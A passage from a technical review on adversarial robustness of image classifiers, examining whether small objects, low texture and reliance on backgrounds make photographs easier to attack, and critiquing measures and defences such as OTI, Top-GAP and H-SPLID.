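The last test used 200 medical images of polyps in the gut, with hand-drawn masks. The networks outlined the polyps and were scored by F1, which is 1 for a perfect outline and 0 for no overlap. In the examples shown, four polyps with high OTI still scored 0.96 or more under attack, while four with low OTI dropped to between 0 and 0.36. But the same error lowers F1 more when the object is small. An outline 5 pixels too far to the left scores 0.95 on a square 100 pixels wide and 0.75 on one 20 pixels wide, so some of the difference between the two groups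 would appear even if the attack moved every outline by the same amount.

### Photographs the network already got wrong

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) examined unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong and attributed many of the errors to small objects and distracting backgrounds. In one test on 7,373 such photographs, accuracy rose from 16.9% to 27.0% when the researchers doubled the size of each one.

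Liang and colleagues' published formula for the success rate counts such errors as successful attacks, and their paper describes no step that removes them. By contrast, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, kept only photographs that all seven of their networks classified correctly, which left 19,025 of the 50,000.

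A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the victim's error rate without an attack is higher by $\Delta$ among the low-OTI photographs than in the whole set. Suppose also that the attack fools the same share $q$ of the correctly classified photographs in both groups, and that photographs already misclassified stay that way. The low-OTI group will then show a gain of

$$\Delta\,(1-q)$$

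even though its correctly classified photographs are no easier to attack.

With $\Delta = 13$ points and $q = 60\%$, the gain is 5.2 points, compared with 13.39 in the main test. To produce a gain of 13.39 this way, $\Delta$ would have to be 33 points. That is large, but Borji's ObjectNet crops, which enlarged the object and removed its surroundings, raised clean accuracy by 20 to 30 points.

The result for adversarially trained victims is much more open to doubt. Perturbations made on an ordinary network tend to have little effect on such victims, so most of the "successes" could be errors the victims already made without the perturbation. If $q$ is 5%, a $\Delta$ of 13 points gives a gain of 12.4, slightly more than the measured 12.24.

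Targeted attacks largely avoid the problem, because a photograph that the victim model already misclassifies will rarely have the particular wrong label the attacker has chosen. The gain of 6.79 points is therefore the best evidence in the table that low-OTI photographs are easier to attack. Unfortunately, the ablation by area and texture covered only untargeted attacks. Even the query-based result may include some prior errors, since a misclassified photograph needs no perturbation and would lower its group's average if the researchers counted it as zero.

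### Classes, masks and sample size

Ranking photographs by object area also partly ranks them by class, because some objects, such as tennis balls, tend to fill less of the frame than others, such as fire engines. Classes also differ in how easy they are to attack. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports DeepFool perturbations on AlexNet and VGG-19 for 16,500 ImageNet photographs, 20 from each of 825 classes. The size of the perturbations relative to the image ranged over several orders of magnitude, and photographs of the same class had similar sensitivities.

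A class could be vulnerable for reasons unrelated to object size, for example because it closely resembles another class, as many dog breeds do however large the dog appears in the photograph. Liang and his co-authors ranked photographs from all classes together, so their gains combine differences between classes with differences within them. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs per class, so taking the five with the smallest objects from each class would also give a 10% sample, but with every class equally represented. The harps suggest an effect within a class, but they are only illustrations.

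The masks are another weak point because they rely on the labelled object being the conspicuous one, which is least likely when that object is small. If the detector marks a boat instead of a gull, the photograph gets too high an area ratio, which should weaken the measured relationship between object size and vulnerability. If the detector finds nothing conspicuous and leaves the mask almost empty, the photograph goes into the group that should be easiest to attack. A low ratio would then partly reflect the detector's difficulty in detecting the object, and since the detector is a neural network, other networks might have difficulty with the same picture. Hand-drawn boxes, which exist for ImageNet, would avoid this second error.

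Chance is less of a concern for the main result, even though all the figures come from single runs, because the lowest 10% contains 5,000 photographs. The standard error of a success rate in a sample of that size is at most 0.7 points. The query-based and polyp tests are less reliable because their lowest 10% contains only 100 and 20 photographs, respectively. Even with larger samples, results can vary widely. When Ozbulak and his co-authors drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 photographs from their set, the highest and lowest transfer success rates for the same pair of networks differed by up to 12.5 points.

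### Nearness to the boundary, or fine texture

Liang and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. The first is that shrinking or blurring an object removes information that distinguishes its class, which moves the picture closer to the decision boundary. They call this movement a degradation vector and regard OTI as a rough estimate of its length. The second is that an object with strong texture may better withstand adversarial perturbations, because these are thought to have much of their energy in fine and medium-fine patterns.

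The first explanation is hard to disagree with, since a photograph that a small perturbation can change is near the boundary by definition. What needs explaining is why small objects would be there. By the linear approximation that DeepFool uses, the L2 distance is

$$\rho \approx \frac{g}{b},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the scores of the top two classes and $b$ is the L2 norm of that gap's gradient. An object that gives the network little information should have a small $g$. A photograph could also be close to the boundary because $b$ is large, meaning that the network responds strongly to small changes in it.

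The frequency explanation assumes that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency, which is disputed. A footnote in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) notes that blurring perturbations often reveals significant low-frequency components, and suggests that people may just notice the high-frequency part more. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that ImageNet networks had their smallest margins at low frequencies, where fine texture on the object would seem to offer little protection.

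Contrast alone might explain the texture result, without involving frequency. Doubling a picture's contrast doubles every Sobel response, and it also doubles the distance to the decision boundary for a linear classifier with no constant term. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) compared image contrasts on five datasets with four attacks and two defences, and found that networks were usually more robust when contrast was higher, with or without a defence.

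An attack restricted to low frequencies would help separate the explanations. If fine texture protects an object by withstanding fine perturbations, OTI should lose much of its predictive power under such an attack. If low-OTI photographs are close to the boundary because they contain little information about the class, they should still need smaller perturbations. One could also compare photographs with the same score gap $g$. If OTI still predicted which were easier to attack, lack of class information could not be the whole reason.

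### Predictions from the network itself

Liang and colleagues describe OTI as model-free, meaning that it needs no classifier trained on the task, although its saliency detector is a neural network. They did not test OTI against earlier methods, which used a classifier's own outputs or gradients.

The simplest such predictor is the classifier's confidence. Ozbulak and his co-authors divided each photograph's second-highest class probability by its highest, so a ratio near 1 means that the top two classes were almost equally probable. Under PGD, the correlation between this ratio and the smallest perturbation that transferred was −0.64 in L2 and −0.58 in L-infinity. Two other attacks gave correlations between −0.54 and −0.66. Ozbulak and his co-authors had first removed every misclassified photograph, so existing errors cannot explain these correlations.

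Small objects may well make networks less confident, so OAR and OTI could be predicting attacks mainly through confidence. Size would still matter, but through the score gap, as in the first explanation. A comparison that included both size and confidence would show whether size improves the prediction beyond confidence alone.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, argued that confidence is an inadequate substitute for distance. They estimated the distance to the boundary with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They called an image attackable if an L-infinity perturbation below 0.05 was enough, and robust if it took more than 0.39. They then trained small detectors to recognise both kinds from the internal representations of three networks, and tested them with a fourth network that the detectors had never seen. F1 here combines the share of flagged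 images that are correct with the share of the wanted images found. On CIFAR-100 the scores were:

| Images to find | Fourth network's confidence | Confidence of the other three | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on all four networks | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust on all four networks | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

The detector was far better than confidence at finding the rare robust images, but hardly better at finding the attackable ones, which are the images OTI is meant to find. Raina and Gales also ranked images by the size of the perturbation each attack needed. On any one network, the ranking under FGSM had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 with the rankings under five other attacks. An image's rank therefore doesn't depend much on the attack used, but these results don't identify the visible property responsible for that rank.

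Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, clipped the gradient of the loss and measured the share of its components equal to zero. Inputs with the lowest share of zeros were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly chosen ones, and the measure carried over from one architecture to another. A linear model also predicts that fewer zeros mean greater susceptibility, since an L-infinity attacker gains from every input component with a nonzero weight.

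This result seems to conflict with the one about small objects. If a network responded only to the object, the gradient for a photograph of a small gull would be nearly all zeros, and the photograph should be among the hardest to attack. Both findings can be true if networks also respond to the background, or if photographs of small objects have larger gradients for some other reason. Measuring the share of zeros separately on the object and on the background would help show which explanation is right.

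### The missing regression of distance on area

No published study seems to have measured the distance to the boundary for ordinary photographs and regressed it on object area. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, came close in September 2026, with a network that detects pedestrians in street scenes. For each person they took the gap $g$ between the logarithms of the detector's confidence and its threshold, the gradient norm $b$, and the curvature $\kappa$ along the steepest path, and estimated the distance at which the person would vanish:

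$$r = \frac{2g}{b + \sqrt{b^2 - 2\kappa g}}$$

When $\kappa$ is zero, this is $g/b$. The estimate for the person easiest to hide in each picture predicted how many steps PGD would need, with a rank correlation of 0.975 on one dataset and 0.922 on another. A second attack gave lower correlations, 0.607 and 0.701. Xu and colleagues checked whether the number of people in the picture affected these correlations, but not whether the people's size did. Testing size could show whether small pedestrians are easier to hide because $g$ is small or because $b$ is large.

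*PatchCleanser* (2021), which proposed a defence against adversarial patches, measured object size directly from ImageNet's hand-drawn boxes and found that the defence could guarantee the right answer more often for larger objects. This rate also varied greatly between classes. But the patch covered 2% of the pixels, enough to hide an object the size of the gull, so the result is weak evidence about small perturbations.

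*PatchCensor* (2021) reports retraining two patch defences on CIFAR-10 pictures that had been shrunk and padded back to full size. One defence classifies each picture many times, each time from a strip 4 pixels wide, and takes a vote. The winning class's lead narrowed as the pictures shrank. When they were shrunk to 20 pixels wide, the lead was often below the 16 votes needed to guarantee the answer against a 5-pixel patch. Much of this follows from the defence's design, since 9 of the 32 strips contain only padding at that width.

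A regression for small perturbations could take the form

$$\log \rho_i = \alpha_{y_i} + \beta \log a_i + \gamma \log c_i + \text{error},$$

where $a_i$ is the object area ratio of photograph $i$, $c_i$ is the object's contrast with its background, and each class $y$ has its own constant $\alpha_y$. The slope $\beta$ would connect the photographs to the theory of simple pictures, because each rule predicts a different pair of values when all the pictures have the same number of pixels:

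| Rule | $\beta$ in L2 | $\beta$ in L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear classifier for an object in one fixed place | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean brightness | 1 | 1 |
| Object size has no effect | 0 | 0 |

The researchers would include only photographs that the network classifies correctly, and would measure $\rho$ on the network itself with an attack that seeks the smallest perturbation. A rough version might need no new attacks, because Ozbulak and his co-authors published statistics for each of their 19,025 photographs and ImageNet's bounding boxes give approximate object areas. The perturbations in that study had to transfer between networks, so the result would still describe transfer better than distance, but it would be unaffected by errors made before the attack and could compare photographs within each class.

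## Whether networks that rely on the background are easier to attack

Many researchers have linked reliance on the background to adversarial vulnerability, but nobody seems to have tested the link directly by comparing how much networks rely on the background with how far photographs are from the networks' decision boundaries. The link seems plausible because a network that uses the sea to recognise a small gull may be easy to attack by changing the sea, which fills most of the photograph. The closest indirect evidence suggests the opposite, because networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations often rely on the background more than ordinary networks do.

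### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao and colleagues grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, and called the result ImageNet-9. They separated objects from backgrounds and recombined them. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the object blacked out or covered by more background, labelled about 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

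Object size accounts for a little of this. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on pictures with the objects removed, probably because the size of the blacked-out box gives some information about the class.

The background gap is the accuracy a network loses when objects are moved from backgrounds of their own class to random ones. It was 14.3 percentage points for a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes and 6.0 for one trained on all of ImageNet. More training images and finer classes explained little of the difference.

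Xiao and colleagues then searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made it classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. The 87.5% figure is high partly because the search could choose from many backgrounds. On random backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes misclassified only about 24% of the pictures.

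These background swaps change the image far too much to show how near the decision boundary is. If the background fills three quarters of a 224-pixel photograph and a swap changes its values by 0.3 on average, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 100, more than 30 times the usual ImageNet budget.

### Adding noise to one region

A gentler test keeps the original background and adds random noise to it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected object masks for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. They added Gaussian noise to the object alone or to the background alone, at seven strengths from 30/255 to 210/255. If $a_{fg}$ is a network's accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the mean of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

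$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean. If accuracy is 90% under background noise and 70% under object noise, the mean is 80%, the gap is 20 points and the largest possible gap is 40 points, so RFS is 0.5. A negative RFS means that background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of the groups tested, much lower than that of ordinary ResNets. Networks trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, had the next lowest. Vision transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew, while ResNets hardly changed. Transformers that divide the picture into larger patches had lower RFS. Sensitivity also varied by class, and many networks were more sensitive to the background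 than to the object in pictures of ships.

Equal noise per pixel gives the larger region more noise in total, as it does in attacks, but Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found similar results when they equalised the L2 norm of the noise. They also trained a new final layer for each network, which brought every network above 90% accuracy on clean pictures, so differences in clean accuracy explain little of the ranking.

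For a linear classifier, this test is closely related to distance. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on the object moves the score by a typical amount $\sigma\|w_O\|_2$, where $w_O$ contains the weights on the object's pixels. Accuracy under the noise therefore depends on $\rho_O = |f|/\|w_O\|_2$, the margin when only the object can change. The same holds for the background margin $\rho_B$, and the two together give the full L2 distance:

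$$\frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{\rho_O^2} + \frac{1}{\rho_B^2}$$

A classifier with $\rho_O = 1$ and $\rho_B = 2$ is more sensitive to the object, and its boundary is 0.89 away. A classifier with $\rho_O = 2$ and $\rho_B = 1.5$ is more sensitive to the background, but its boundary is farther away, at 1.2. RFS is designed to compare the two margins regardless of their overall size, so it can't rank even linear classifiers by their distance to the boundary.

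### Generated backgrounds and larger networks

Image generators can now replace a background without the visible seams of cutting and pasting. Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, kept the object and had a diffusion model paint new surroundings from a text description. For adversarial backgrounds, they also adjusted the generator's internal values to make a ResNet-50 fail. The average accuracies of seven ordinary ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs were:

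| Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% |
| Painted from a caption of the photograph | 91.1% |
| New colours | 83.4% |
| New textures | 81.6% |
| Adversarial | 21.7% |

The paper's main figures are accuracy drops of 13.64 points for ordinary background changes and 68.71 for adversarial ones, but these are measured against ImageNet-E, an earlier set of edited pictures. The drops from the original photographs are 16.16 points for textures and 76.06 for adversarial backgrounds. The colour and texture figures come from the text description that lowered accuracy the most.

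The accuracy of ResNet-50 itself fell to 2.0% on the adversarial backgrounds, and that of the other six networks fell to between 14% and 32%. The attack could change the background by any amount, so these results show how badly a background can mislead a network, but not how small a change would be enough. Adversarially trained ResNets did better on these backgrounds when their training budget had been larger, but they still lost considerable accuracy on ordinary new backgrounds.

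Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, asked whether errors on new backgrounds come from the background. They studied 18 versions of CLIP and similar networks, which label a picture by comparing it with text. Their method groups similar patches of a picture, stops the network from using each group in turn, and records how much the match with the text weakens. They attributed an error to the background if the groups that mattered most to the wrong answer overlapped mainly with the background.

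For one CLIP network, only 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet were background-driven, while 46.6% were confusions between similar classes, such as two kinds of ape. Accuracy lost on unusual backgrounds is therefore a poor measure of reliance. The researchers then used an image editor to put objects from 33 classes on 20 kinds of background, and made versions with the object shrunk. Three networks trained on the same two billion captioned pictures, from smallest to largest, gave these results:

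| Network | Accuracy, new background | Background-driven share of errors | Accuracy, object shrunk | Background-driven share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 60.2% | 16.4% | 31.0% | 33.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |

Making the network larger improved accuracy slightly, but the share of errors due to the background barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that scaling alone cannot remove these errors, and they recommend training data that shows objects outside their usual surroundings.

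Shrinking the object had a much larger effect. For ViT-bigG, background-driven errors rose from about 7% of all pictures to 22%. This suggests one way object size could affect robustness, since a network may rely more on the background when a small object gives it less information. However, some of the increase could come from the measurement, because the method works with whole patches, and a patch that covers a very small object also covers some background. The share was highest, at 50.7%, for a network with large patches, where this problem would be worst.

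### Why resisting attacks can favour the background

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) offers an explanation for the low RFS of adversarially trained networks. The explanation uses a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from normally distributed features. Core features determine $Y$, apart from some noise. Spurious features are correlated with them but add no information about $Y$ once the core features are known, so ordinary training with enough data gives the spurious features no weight.

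An attack of size $\epsilon$ in a given norm can move the prediction by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $\theta$ contains the model's weights and $q$ depends on the attacker's norm. If $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical prediction error without an attack, the expected squared error under attack is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi},\quad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$$

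Adversarial training therefore trades accuracy against the size of the weights, measured by $\|\theta\|_q$. For an L1 attacker, who is limited in the sum of the absolute changes, this norm is the largest absolute weight. For an L2 attacker, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an L-infinity attacker, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

A smaller example, which is not in their paper, shows why the norm matters. Suppose one core feature equals $Y$ and one spurious feature is an exact multiple of it, so any mixture of the two can predict perfectly. An attack of size 1 can then move the prediction by these amounts:

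| Attacker's norm | Core feature only | Best mixture, features of equal scale | Best mixture, spurious feature three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Against L1 and L2 attackers, spreading weight over more features makes the model more robust, because the attacker has to divide the perturbation budget between them. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full budget at once, so spreading the weight does not help. In that case, using the spurious feature makes the model more robust only if that feature has a larger scale, since the model can then use a smaller weight.

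Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found the same pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features that were only partly correlated. Under L1 and L2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the attack budget. Under L-infinity attacks, it grew only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. When they broke the correlation, models that used all the features were consistently hurt more than models that used only the core ones.

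The condition for L-infinity attacks may be more complicated. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, trained a linear classifier on artificial data, perturbed the data to attack it, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. L-infinity perturbations could reduce reliance on the spurious feature if its correlation with the label was moderate, or if the correlation was strong but the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. If the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly, both L2 and L-infinity perturbations could increase reliance on it. Perturbing the data at every training step gave similar results, but all the experiments used examples with only two numbers each.

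### Adversarially trained networks on real pictures

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for L2 and ten for L-infinity, covering five budgets and two network sizes. On ImageNet-9, nine of the L2 networks and five of the L-infinity networks had a larger background gap than the ordinary networks. A ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when random backgrounds replaced backgrounds of the right class, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

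A similar difference appeared on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which 95% of the training pictures show land birds on land or water birds on water. All ten L2 networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when the background did not match the bird, as did six of the ten L-infinity networks.

The evidence for L2 training is fairly strong, though the ten networks differ only in size and budget, so they aren't independent tests. For L-infinity training, five or six out of ten is about what one would expect if the training had no effect. This fits the linear model if backgrounds usually have no larger scale than objects, but nobody has measured their scale as the model defines it. *Noise or Signal* also found that adversarial training did not help reduce the background gap.

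Adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings, than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. They had no such shortfall on blurred or noisy ImageNet pictures. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi attribute the difference to broken correlations between objects and backgrounds, but ObjectNet also changes the camera angle, so some of the loss may be unrelated to the background.

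Their last experiment tested the reverse, whether reliance affects robustness. They gave CIFAR-10 pictures a slight colour shift, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five, and trained ResNet-18 networks without adversarial training. The more reliably the colour indicated the class, the higher the accuracy under attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations of colour with class was up to four times as large under attack as without one. Although the test pictures kept the same correlation and the tint covered the object as well as the background, the experiment shows that a cue unrelated to the object's shape can make a network harder to attack.

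### When the background is useful

Less reliance on the background is not always better, even without an attacker. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, compared whole photographs with crops around an automatically located object. They tested ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP2, a larger network trained on pictures with text:

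| Test set | ConvNeXt, whole | ConvNeXt, crop | SigLIP2, whole | SigLIP2, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 77.2% |
| Hard ImageNet (objects closely tied to their backgrounds) | 81.3% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 57.3% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them) | 10.4% | 30.0% | 60.9% | 64.6% |

Cropping helped ConvNeXt greatly on unusual photographs but reduced SigLIP2's accuracy on ordinary ones. For fungi, which often grow in particular surroundings, cropping lowered the accuracy of a specialised biology network from 18.6% to 13.6%. Some of these losses occurred because the crop missed the object. On Hard ImageNet, combining the crop with the whole photograph slightly reduced SigLIP2's accuracy, but improved it when the researchers used the true label to find the object.

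Janouskova and colleagues therefore object to calling every link between object and background spurious. Their rule for combining the two views keeps the prediction with the higher weighted confidence. For both networks, it outperformed classifying the whole photograph on every dataset in the table except Hard ImageNet. They did not test small adversarial perturbations, so the results concern only how useful context is for recognition.

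### Reliance and distance to the boundary

Photographs lie much farther from the decision boundary in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, and networks trained against L2 attacks also tend to have larger background gaps. Across these two groups, greater reliance on the background goes with greater distance. Adversarial training changes both, so this pattern does not show that reliance causes the distance.

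The two measures can also give different results within one network. For Tian and colleagues' images of cats on white backgrounds, testing only clean predictions would have missed most of the effect. *Top-GAP* is based on the expectation that a network that uses the background less is less vulnerable to attacks on it, but it does not measure distance.

Simple geometry suggests that relying on the background could make a network harder or easier to attack, depending on the picture. Suppose every picture is at an L2 distance of 4 from the boundary of a linear classifier that uses only the object, and pictures with typical backgrounds are at a distance of 3 from the boundary of one that uses only the background. With the best linear classifier that uses both, a picture with a typical background, such as a gull over the sea, is at a distance of $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$, so it is harder to attack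 than when the classifier uses only the object. If the background belongs to the other class, as with a gull in a car park, the distance falls to $(4^2 - 3^2)/5 = 1.4$, and the picture is much easier to attack.

Measuring distance only on ordinary photographs could therefore make reliance on the background look protective, even if the same networks are easy to attack on unusual photographs. ImageNet-9 already contains versions of the same objects on matched and mismatched backgrounds. To test the link directly, researchers could find the smallest successful perturbation for each version, using networks with the same design but different background gaps.

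## Training networks to rely on the object

To test whether reliance on the background makes a network easier to attack, researchers can train a network to rely on the object and then attack it. This is a more direct test than comparing existing networks, which can't show the effect because they differ in many other ways. Researchers have tried to train such networks by perturbing only the backgrounds of training pictures, by limiting how many positions in the last feature map can affect the answer, and by splitting the network's internal representation in two. Unlike masks at the input, these methods leave the background in the picture, so an attacker can still change it.

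### How much a network could gain

For a linear classifier under an L-infinity attack, the object margin $\rho_O$ and the background margin $\rho_B$ give the full distance $\rho$ without the squares that appear under L2:

$$\frac{1}{\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho_O} + \frac{1}{\rho_B}$$

Suppose the object margin is 2/255 and the background margin is 6/255. The full distance is then 1.5/255, and ignoring the background completely would raise it to 2/255. If the margins are swapped, the full distance is still 1.5/255, but ignoring the background completely would raise it to 6/255.

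Even in a deep network, the full distance $\rho$ can't exceed the object margin $\rho_O$. If training improves robustness only to background attacks, the object margin doesn't change, so the nearest boundary may be no farther away than before. If a training method works purely by making the network ignore the background, $\rho_B$ should grow by the largest factor, $\rho$ by a smaller one, and $\rho_O$ should stay the same.

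### Adversarial backgrounds in the training pictures

*Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* describes the simplest method, from 2019. It is ordinary adversarial training, except that the attacker can't change the middle of the picture. The researchers trained small convolutional networks against 100 steps of PGD, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the average losses were:

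| Training | No attack | Whole picture attacked | Background attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.214 | 54.00 | 2.96 |
| Adversarial, whole picture | 0.405 | 2.34 | 0.52 |
| Adversarial, background only | 0.211 | 45.37 | 0.23 |

Background-only training lowered the loss under background attacks by 92%. It did not raise the loss on unperturbed pictures, whereas whole-picture training nearly doubled it. But the gain from background-only training was almost entirely limited to attacks on the background. Under whole-picture attacks, the network's loss was still 45.37. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30, so this one was giving high probability to wrong classes.

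The attack budget of 0.3 is extreme for CIFAR-10, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and even whole-picture training did no better than giving every class equal probability. On MNIST, background-only training did protect against whole-picture attacks, with a loss of 0.55 compared with 68.19 after ordinary training. This may be because the digits' strokes extended beyond the protected middle. The networks were tested only against PGD, the attack used in their training, so it is unclear how well they would resist a different one.

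### Limiting how many positions count

*Top-GAP*, from 2024, changes the last steps of a convolutional network instead of its training pictures. The network combines feature maps of several sizes into one map per class, typically 56 by 56 positions. Top-GAP scores each class by averaging only the $k$ largest of the map's 3,136 values, and a penalty on the sum of the absolute values pushes the rest of the map towards zero. The averaging is the same as global max pooling when $k = 1$ and global average pooling when $k = 3{,}136$.

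Choosing $k$ means guessing how much of the picture the object fills. The gull in its 32 by 32 pixel square covers 8 by 8 positions, so $k = 64$ would fit it, and the network would no longer average the gull's response with those of 3,072 background positions. But the top $k$ positions can be anywhere in the picture, and each class has its own, so an attacker can still draw traces of a tern on the sea if they are strong enough to rank among the $k$ highest values in the tern map.

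To compare the two regions, the researchers used photographs of 200 bird species with outlined birds. They ran FGSM at 1/255 on the bird alone and on the background alone, and subtracted the second success rate from the first. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Network | Ordinary | Top-GAP |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 7.8 | 13.2 |

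The ordinary networks were thus about equally vulnerable to attacks on either region. Top-GAP widened the difference, but that alone doesn't show that the background became harder to attack. The gap could grow from 2 to 6.5 points if attack success rates of 60% and 58% fell to 46.5% and 40%, or if they rose to 66.5% and 60%. A fall is more likely, because accuracy under whole-picture PGD at 1/255 also rose, from 0% to 11.1% for ResNet-18. If so, the object became harder to attack too, which wouldn't happen in a network that merely ignored the background.

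Top-GAP probably reduces reliance on the background somewhat. It raised the accuracy of networks trained on the bird photographs by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points when the researchers tested them on birds pasted onto new backgrounds.

### Whether Top-GAP hides the gradients

The most striking result is on CIFAR-10, where a network without adversarial training seemed almost as robust as networks with it. The accuracies at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 were:

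| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-GAP ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 51.7% | 31.3% | 34.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training with FGSM | 81% | – | 47.6% | – |
| ResNet-50, standard adversarial training | 84.9% | 55.2% | – | – |

A gradient-based attack can fail even when the boundary is close if the gradient is zero or points in an unhelpful direction, as with the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Top-GAP could cause such a failure because it averages only $k$ positions per class, so the gradient of the score with respect to every other position in the map is exactly zero. An attacker therefore can't tell from the gradient that raising the value at a background position slightly further would bring it into the average.

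Accuracy fell from 51.7% to 31.3% when the attack ran for 50 steps instead of 20, so the shorter attack had missed many perturbations within the budget. *Top-GAP* treats the 34.3% accuracy that remained under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, as evidence against hidden gradients. Some of the improvement may well be real, since the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero under the same search. But Square Attack also lowered accuracy more than the 20-step attack, which had full access to the gradients, and this would be expected if the gradients were misleading.

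The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 31.3%, well below the 47.6% of the adversarially trained ResNet-18, and it could be much lower. The reported tests don't include AutoAttack or a suitable adaptive attack, which would compute gradients as if the network averaged every position. On ImageNet, where the budget was only 1/255, accuracy under 40 steps of PGD rose from 0% to 1.0% for a VGG network and to 5.9% for ResNet-18. The researchers' main aim was to make networks easier to interpret, and they did not intend Top-GAP to compete with adversarial training.

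### H-SPLID: splitting the representation

*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate useful from irrelevant information inside the network. In its introductory example, two MNIST digits appear side by side and the network must identify the left one. An ordinary network identified 96.9% correctly, but only 31.8% when PGD could alter the right digit with a budget of 1.0, the full brightness range. A network trained with H-SPLID identified 87.5% correctly under the same attack, although its training did not indicate which half of the image mattered.

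Just before its last layer, a ResNet-18 describes each picture by 512 numbers, or features. H-SPLID gives each feature a mask value of 1 (salient) or 0 (non-salient), and passes only the salient ones to the last layer. To decide what belongs where, it uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other. For $n$ examples,

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K H L H)$$

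$K$ is a table of how similar each pair of examples is in the first variable, and $L$ is the same for the second. $H$ subtracts the row and column averages. The trace then multiplies matching entries and adds them up, so HSIC is large when examples that are alike in one variable are also alike in the other.

For example, a dataset might contain four photographs: a bear on snow, a bear on grass, a zebra on snow and a zebra on grass. Two photographs have an animal similarity of 1 if their animals match and 0 otherwise, and background similarity is defined the same way. Centering the similarities makes every entry $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. Comparing the animal with itself gives sixteen products of $+0.25$, so HSIC is $4/9$. Comparing the animal with the background gives eight positive and eight negative products, which cancel, so HSIC is 0. If both bears stood on snow and both zebras on grass, HSIC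 between animal and background would also be $4/9$, and the data could not distinguish the effect of the animal from that of the background. Miklautz and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The training loss has five terms with adjustable weights:

$$\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_n + \lambda_4\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_s) + \lambda_5\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_n)$$

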